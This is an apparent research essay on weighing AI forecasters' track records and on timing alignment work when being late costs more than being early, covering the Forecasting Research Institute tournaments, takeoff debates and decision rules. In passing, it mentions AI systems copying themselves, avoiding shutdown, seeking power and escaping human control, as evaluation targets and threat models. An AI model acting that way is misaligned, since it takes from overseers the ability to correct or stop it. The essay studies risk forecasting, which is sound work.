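This is the main obstacle to choosing a worldview by its record, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Nobody knows yet which forecasts for 2100 are right, so the institute could only compare participants' short-run accuracy with what they believed about 2100, not with whether those beliefs were correct. If skill carries over, the participants who were more accurate in the short run should also be closer to the truth about 2100. The two groups could still have the same typical forecast if the less accurate group's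 was already about right.

Two sides with different worldviews may have made similar short-run forecasts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When two views give a result the same probability, the result isn't evidence for one over the other, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change this.

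The mix of questions could also hide a real relationship between concern about AI and accuracy about AI. Someone who generally expects dramatic change would lose points on the questions about climate technology and unlikely events, and gain points on the AI benchmarks. The two effects could cancel out, leaving an overall correlation near zero.

The analysis also could not have detected a weak relationship. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15. If half of the variation in measured accuracy was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, within that margin. Beliefs about risk are also hard to measure. According to another comment on the announcement, when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the effect was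 probably smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

The sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were especially open to strange ideas, which might explain their higher estimates of risk. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement may reflect general attitudes to risk rather than beliefs about AI.

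Because long-run answers come so slowly, the tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Skill at this was associated with low estimates of the risk from AI. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave a 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. The best fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24%, but there were only five of them. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Predicting colleagues' views well is weak evidence that a forecaster knows what AI will do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive", and this one has not yet been validated.

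### The search for questions that would move both sides

If existing questions don't distinguish the two views, researchers can look for better ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

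The groups looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well but barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three mainly credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after GPT-4, rather than the sceptics.

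One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, so a yes would worry them. A no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing. Yet for the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

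The report gives examples of how much a useful crux might change one person's estimate of the risk. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a different event with the same 20% chance would move the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. These are big changes, but the average over both outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 25% for the first person and 1% for the second. This is true of anyone who updates consistently, since a person who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. A question can therefore bring two people's estimates closer on average only if they disagree about the likely answer as well as about the risk.

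Such questions were scarce because the groups had different uncertainties. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups. Forecasters have the longest records on these last two subjects, which helps explain why those records have done so little to settle the disagreement.

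The groups' views were also closer together than their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about what would follow powerful AI, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions that followed after humans arrived on most continents.

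The exercise had only 22 participants, and most of the concerned ones were referred by the project's funder or by effective altruists, so it can't rule out a better question. But the 2022 tournament, which had more people and a longer discussion, had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

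### Speed, economic effect and danger

Worldviews combine claims that can be true or false separately. Three well-known views of AI make different claims about how fast capabilities will improve, how soon the economy will change and how dangerous AI will be:

| | Fast takeoff | AI as normal technology | Trend extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Automated research will compress years of progress into one | No fast takeoff | Measured trends will continue |
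| Economy | Very large effects once AI matches experts in every field | Very large effects, through a long process of deployment | Revenue and adoption will follow their own trends |
| Danger | Many holders fear loss of control | Risks arise mainly in deployment, where society can manage them | No forecast, because there is no past series to extend |

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recently adopted the first view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

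The second view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, not to a separate and potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape the results and the speed of development matters less than most people think.

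Evidence on capabilities up to late 2026 favours people who expected fast progress. Trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the older trends in AI task length proved too slow in 2026. Progress in mathematics has been especially quick. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week of the announcement that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

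None of this establishes a fast takeoff, in which AI research speeds itself up. The most relevant evidence is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave that result less than a 4% chance. How much credit believers in a fast takeoff deserve therefore depends on how much less likely the result was under their rivals' views. Narayanan and Kapoor published no probability for it, but if a rival would have given it 1%, the evidence would favor the aggressive model by less than 4 to 1.

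Surprises about capabilities would also undermine their view less than their critics sometimes assume. They consider technical progress more predictable than its social effects, and cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, as an example. They call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were, overall, wrong even in direction, a point Kokotajlo conceded.

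The economic record so far fits the view that AI is a normal technology well. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, and *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way. This counts against anyone who predicted rapid disruption by now, but not against everyone who believes in a fast takeoff. Patel, for example, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He and Narayanan would both have expected modest effects in 2026, so seeing them barely favors either view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). AI companies' revenue, however, has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

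Critics of the normal-technology view can accept its economic claim and reject the rest. *AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion, but says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

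Events have provided almost no direct evidence about how dangerous AI is. In the tournament, the experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1, enough to raise an observer's confidence in them from 50% to 50.1%. Forecasts of higher risk are only slightly easier to test. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). A year without a takeover would favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by 1.1 to 1.

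Evidence about the speed of AI progress can indirectly change beliefs about danger, but the tournament suggests that it wouldn't resolve the disagreement. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Even a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming by 2070 would typically see less risk than the experts saw without that certainty. A forecaster who has been right about benchmarks therefore deserves more weight on capabilities, a little more on danger, and perhaps no extra weight on the economy.

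A view can also be too flexible to earn credence from its track record. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a framework of causes, not a set of specific effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI recursively improving itself. This condition shows what would change his mind, but it also means the framework wouldn't count as wrong if the development that believers in a fast takeoff consider most likely happened. To compare the two views before any such discontinuity, an observer would need Narayanan's probability that one will occur by a given date.

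### Choosing winners after the fact

Any large group of forecasters is likely to include some with excellent records through luck alone. If 1,000 people flip a coin to answer ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one will get all ten right. Journalists may still treat that person as an expert on what happens next.

Qu and colleagues tested whether any individual forecaster beat the simple average of their peers, using monthly forecasts of 14 economic variables by hundreds of forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. Some seemed to when the comparisons were made separately. But after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, which exceeded a thousand in some tests, they found no meaningful evidence that anyone did, so someone already using the average would have had no reason to search for a better individual forecaster. The best forecasters did clearly beat a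 simple statistical model.

A version of this problem arises in AI forecasting when people select the winners and then report what those winners believe about risk. In the comments on the tournament's announcement, a reader listed forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his yearly contests. At least three of them, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader thought this hinted that better forecasters might be more worried, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias may have played a part. The tournament's near-zero correlation is better evidence because it also covers participants who did badly.

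Kokotajlo's 2021 essay needs the same caution. It became well known in the AI safety community, and people still cite it in large part because it was accurate, while many other predictions from 2021 have been forgotten. Because the essay is detailed, luck is a less likely explanation for its accuracy than it would be for a few correct yes-or-no answers. *AI 2027* is still the fairer test, since readers knew whose forecast it was before the results came in. Observers can do the same with any forecaster, using old results to choose whom to follow and only later results to decide how much to trust them.

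### What a quick change of mind shows

Patel writes that earlier in 2026 he would probably have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Three months of debate and progress in mathematics changed his mind. *AI 2027* also brought its dates sharply forward in 2026, after pushing them back in 2025. Changes like these could show that a forecaster responds well to evidence, or that the first forecast was poor.

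Probability theory offers a partial test. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and whose probabilities are sound, should later raise it to 60% at most one time in six. If they did so more often, their later forecasts would average more than 10%, and they should have started higher. A single jump from 10% to 60% therefore doesn't show a mistake. A forecaster who makes such jumps on a third of their questions either started out overconfident or overreacted to news. The test needs many unrelated questions, though, and most of the revisions in autumn 2026 had the same causes.

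Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably updating too slowly, like the economists who repeatedly lowered their growth forecasts before recessions. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the opposite fault, overreacting to a single event. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and disappointed many users. They question how good the evidence for someone's view of where AI is heading could have been if one product changed it.

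An evaluator can give revisions the right amount of credit by weighting each forecast's score by how long the forecast stood. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance throughout 2026, while another says 10% for ten months and then 80%, and the event later happens. The second has a better Brier score for the last two months (0.04 against 0.16) but a much worse average for the year (0.68 against 0.16). Someone making a decision in December might reasonably listen to the second forecaster, though anyone who relied on them in March would have been badly misled.

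It also matters whether a forecaster moved before other people did. Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, published eight days before his essay, so his readers could have made the same revision from that evidence. He deserves credit for responding to it and explaining his reasons, but less than someone who had predicted the speed-up. Narayanan was still defending his view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). That would be stubborn if his view had made the year's events very unlikely, and reasonable if it had allowed for them. An observer can't tell whether he was being stubborn or reasonable without probabilities from before those events.

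## Planning alignment work when late and early errors cost different amounts

Alignment researchers must choose projects before anyone knows which worldview is right. The best date for them to be ready depends on how likely AI is to arrive by then, and on how bad it would be to be ready too late or too early. Economists have studied choices like this since at least 1969, when Clive Granger published a paper on forecasting when errors in one direction are worse than equal errors in the other.

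### Forecasts for people with unequal costs

Costs are asymmetric when errors of the same size in opposite directions do different amounts of harm. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, gives the example of catching a plane, where arriving ten minutes early does much less harm than arriving ten minutes late. A traveller who expects the drive to take an hour should therefore allow more than an hour.

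Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, show that when late and early errors do different amounts of harm, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is deliberately biased. A forecaster whose dates are usually too early would fail Mincer and Zarnowitz's test for habitual errors, but may be giving sensible dates to people for whom a late forecast does more harm than an early one. Granger's solution is for forecasters to publish the whole probability distribution, so that each user can choose a date based on how much harm each kind of error would do them.

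Granger and Hashem Pesaran argue in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that evaluators should grade forecasts in a way more closely linked to the decisions people make with them. They illustrate this with a choice between two actions when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a safeguard costs a laboratory 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if a dangerous model appeared. The laboratory should add the safeguard whenever the probability is above 5%. Forecasts of 2% and 8% therefore lead to different actions. Forecasts of 10% and 60% lead to the same action, so the difference between them doesn't matter to this laboratory, even though their Brier scores would be far apart.

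### The readiness rule

Planning for an arrival date involves the same trade-off, with many possible dates instead of two outcomes. Suppose each year the safety methods are late causes a loss of *L*, because people are using powerful AI without the methods it needs. Each year they are early causes a loss of *E*, because the methods sit unused or go out of date when the researchers could have done more useful work.

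Let *F* be the probability that AI will have arrived by the planned readiness date. If the planner moves that date slightly later, there are two possible effects:

- With probability *F*, AI has already arrived, and the delay adds cost at the rate *L*.
- With probability 1 − *F*, AI has not arrived, and the delay saves cost at the rate *E*.

The planner should keep moving the date until the two effects balance:

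*L* × *F* = *E* × (1 − *F*), which gives *F* = *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*)

If each year late does nine units of harm and each year early does one, *F* is 1 ÷ 10. On a date with a 5% chance that AI has arrived, waiting another year would add about 0.45 units of expected harm and prevent 0.95, so the planner can wait. On a date with a 20% chance, it would add 1.8 and prevent 0.8, so the date is too late. At 10%, both figures are 0.9. Christoffersen and Diebold derive the same rule for economic forecasts and note that it works for a distribution of any shape.

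Weighting late errors more heavily than early ones can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. A forecaster whose date was one year too late was closer than one whose date was three years too early, but a planner who relied on the first would have had a loss of 9, compared with 3 for the second.

### The rule applied to the August 2026 forecasts

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each of the three authors gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the arrival of an Automated Coder, their milestone for automated coding. The rule turns these into readiness dates:

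| Cost of a late year | Probability of arrival by the readiness date | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times an early year | 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| Same as an early year | 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| One-ninth of an early year | 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, but if being late is nine times as bad as being early, their readiness dates differ by only five months. Any mixture of the two forecasts reaches 10% between January and June 2027, so a planner hardly needs to decide how much weight to give each. The choice matters a great deal if the two errors are equally bad, and if being early is worse, the readiness dates are forty years apart.

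Nobody has measured the ratio of *L* to *E* for alignment research, so nine is only an illustration. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the rule gives the 25th percentile. Assuming probability is spread evenly between the published percentiles, that is about April 2027 for Kokotajlo and May 2028 for Lifland. The ratio therefore matters more to someone who shares Lifland's uncertainty.

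All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If a planner sees a 20% chance that governments or companies will delay it by decades, a 12.5% chance in these forecasts falls to 10% (80% of 12.5%). The planner should therefore use the forecasts' 12.5% date instead of their 10% date. If probability is spread evenly, as before, that date is at most two months later.

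In November 2026 the authors revised their views and forecast a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, for 2027. This implies that Lifland's median for an Automated Coder has moved at least about two years earlier. A planner using the old median would have had to redo their plans, while one using the 10th percentile was already aiming for June 2027, seven months away.

### What the straight-line cost hides

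The rule assumes that the second year of being late costs no more than the first. If AI systems become more capable every month, each extra month without adequate safety methods may do more harm than the one before. Economists often represent costs like these with the LINEX function, which Hal Varian introduced in 1974. If *x* is the number of years late, or minus the number of years early, then

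cost = *b* × (e^(*ax*) − *ax* − 1)

where *b* sets the overall scale and *a* sets how unequal the costs are. When *a* is positive, the cost grows exponentially for lateness and roughly in a straight line for earliness. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, being one year late costs 0.72 and being one year early costs 0.37, a ratio of about 2. At three years the costs are 16.1 and 2.05, a ratio of about 8.

This makes uncertainty much more important. If the arrival date follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the best readiness date is *aσ*²/2 before the average arrival date:

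| Standard deviation | Best lead with LINEX cost, *a* = 1 | Best lead with straight-line cost, nine to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 4 years | 8 years | 5.1 years |

If the forecast follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation doubles the lead under linear loss and quadruples it under LINEX loss. Forecasts of AI arrival have a long tail toward later dates, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

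Being late could also cause a single fixed loss, *K*, regardless of the length of the delay. If an AI system escapes human control before anyone can prevent it, it may not matter whether the right method would have been ready a month later or ten years later. If *E* is the loss from each year of being ready early, the planner should be ready when the yearly chance of AI arriving, given that it has not arrived yet, reaches *E* ÷ *K*, as long as that chance is rising. This threshold is 5% if *K* equals the loss from being ready twenty years early.

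A fixed loss also changes what a planner should do about a date they can't meet. In August, a project that needed a year of work could not have been ready by January 2027. Under the straight-line cost, the planner should finish it as soon as possible, because every month of delay adds to the expected cost. Under the fixed loss, finishing after AI arrives is worth nothing, so the planner should ignore the cases in which the project will be too late and ask how valuable it would be in the others.

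Both versions also assume the planner can't change the arrival date. Lifland and colleagues reject this in their November update. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, so it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Delaying arrival by a year would improve readiness as much as finishing the research a year sooner.

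### The cost of false alarms

If the planner's probabilities are right, a readiness date at the 10th percentile will pass without AI arriving nine times out of ten. When that happens, outsiders may think a prediction has failed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says most people interpret a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If AI takes until 2035, he thinks people working on its risks may have lost much of their influence.

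Something similar happened in August 2025, and it shows that warnings can lose credibility before anyone can tell whether they were wrong. After the disappointing release of GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would now see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent, although progress was still rapid. No important deadline had passed. *AI 2027* had put its main events at least sixteen months later. Thirteen months after Sacks's post, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

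Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology, which sped up the race the warnings were supposed to slow. He also fears that people will ignore warnings when AGI really is close. The publicity argument is plausible, but he doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the companies' own marketing. The argument would also apply to a warning with the right date, so it bears more on how to warn people than on which date to plan for.

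Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends early warnings on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She argues that if losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. She suggests scoring people who give warnings on their whole track record, instead of denouncing them each time a danger fails to appear.

Her calculation holds only if the villagers keep coming, so it matters a great deal how quickly people actually stop responding. If each false alarm made them 5% less likely to respond to the next one, they would respond 36% of the time after 20 false alarms and less than 1% of the time after 99.

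*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act, especially when they interpret an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. But people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, to have been justified even though no eruption followed. Failures to warn before the deadly eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism. Forecasters can also keep their credibility when a forecast is imperfect by being open about uncertainty. The public may have less patience with false alarms about AI, because many people doubt that AI could be catastrophic at all, while the people warned about volcanoes knew that volcanoes erupt.

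People who issue warnings may also have the wrong incentives. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* points out that the agency issuing a warning has different stakes from the people receiving it. An agency that fears for its reputation may give too much weight to false alarms and warn too late. The paper recommends a transparent rule based on the probability of each outcome and the loss from each pairing of warning and outcome.

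A laboratory can avoid part of the problem by preparing for an early date without predicting it. It could aim to have its safety methods ready by June 2027 while saying publicly that it sees a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by then. People could still misquote the warning, but the laboratory could point to the probability it gave.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post, proposes that people who fear imminent catastrophe should step back if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as when the post appeared. This would keep them from postponing the date indefinitely, but the author admits not knowing how to define "basically" the same. The appropriate reaction also depends on the forecast. If probability is spread evenly between the August percentiles, Lifland's forecast implied about an 80% chance that no Automated Coder would exist at the start of 2028, and Kokotajlo's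 implied slightly under 50%. If none exists by then, that would be weak evidence against Lifland's forecast and stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's.

### Long projects under short timelines

A planner who considers only the earliest plausible date will reject all work that takes longer. Ord lists work that usually needs years to produce results, including foundational research, doctorates, new organisations and new fields. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue such work, even though the rest of the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early.

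His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. In March 2026 he gave a 20% chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years, so the risk that the book comes too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

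That conclusion depends heavily on his forecast. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he defines it as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of AGI before 2028. If AGI would make the book useless, then by their estimates the book keeps at most 35 to 65% of its expected value, before counting any chance of AGI from 2028 onwards. If only 35% remained, a long project would have to be nearly three times as valuable as a short one that was sure to finish in time.

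Abandoning a long project also throws away work that someone else could continue. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that researchers can start ambitious programmes now and leave AI agents to carry them on. This approach would favour work that is easy to hand over, such as clearly stated problems with ways to check the answers. It also requires AI that people can trust to do alignment research, which is part of what the research is meant to achieve.

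### Which decisions depend on the date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table combines some of its conclusions with Ord's, and with those of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in the newsletter *Import AI 405* (2025):

| Decision | More valuable if AI arrives by about 2027 | More valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or later |
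|---|---|---|
| Hiring | People who can contribute immediately | Students and people changing careers |
| Research | Detailed plans using existing techniques | Foundational work and new fields |
| Politics | Mandatory testing before release | Support for candidates for junior office, and AI safety work in China |
| Measuring AI and its economic effects | Useful | Useful |

Hiring depends on the date partly because a community takes time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years, but at most 25% larger after one year.

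A planner should also ask where their work would make the most difference. Forethought estimates that, if humans avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because an early, fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Suppose a planner gives the 2027 world a 20% chance and the 2035 world 40%, and accepts the 50% figure. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points in the 2027 world and 1 point in the 2035 world should value them equally:

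- 2027: 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6
- 2035: 0.4 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.6

A funder who could manage only 1 point in either world should focus on 2035, which comes out ahead by 0.6 to 0.2. Forethought likewise concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines, while money has more effect on somewhat longer ones. Forethought presents its estimates as rough, and they rest on judgements nobody can check about the value of whole futures.

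Planners could do the urgent work now and leave the rest for later. Forethought partly agrees, because researchers who prepare for an early date can move to other problems if AI comes late. But it warns that postponing work aimed at later dates can have drawbacks. For example, a research field founded in 2034 would not be mature by 2035.

Regulation is harder to time, because a premature law can provoke opposition to later ones. Clark distinguishes policies that help whenever AI arrives from those that people might regret if it came late. He puts independent testing organisations, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, and more investment in the security of AI developers in the first group. The second includes security strict enough to make laboratories unpleasant to work in, compulsory testing before release, and dramatic public warnings about misuse. He saw the 2024 fight over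 SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as an early sign of such a backlash.

Clark wrote in March 2025 that the safer list would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, but he was unsure whether to support the more drastic measures. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can lead people to support measures well beyond that list, as Lifland and colleagues did when they called for a pause.

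Waiting for certainty isn't a solution either, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though his median estimate was 2038. Legislators could compromise by passing a law early whose strictest requirements apply only when AI systems reach a measured level of ability. Companies would avoid most of the cost of compliance until then, and the law would already be in place if transformative AI came early. The strictest requirements would only take effect in time, however, if tests detected the change soon enough.
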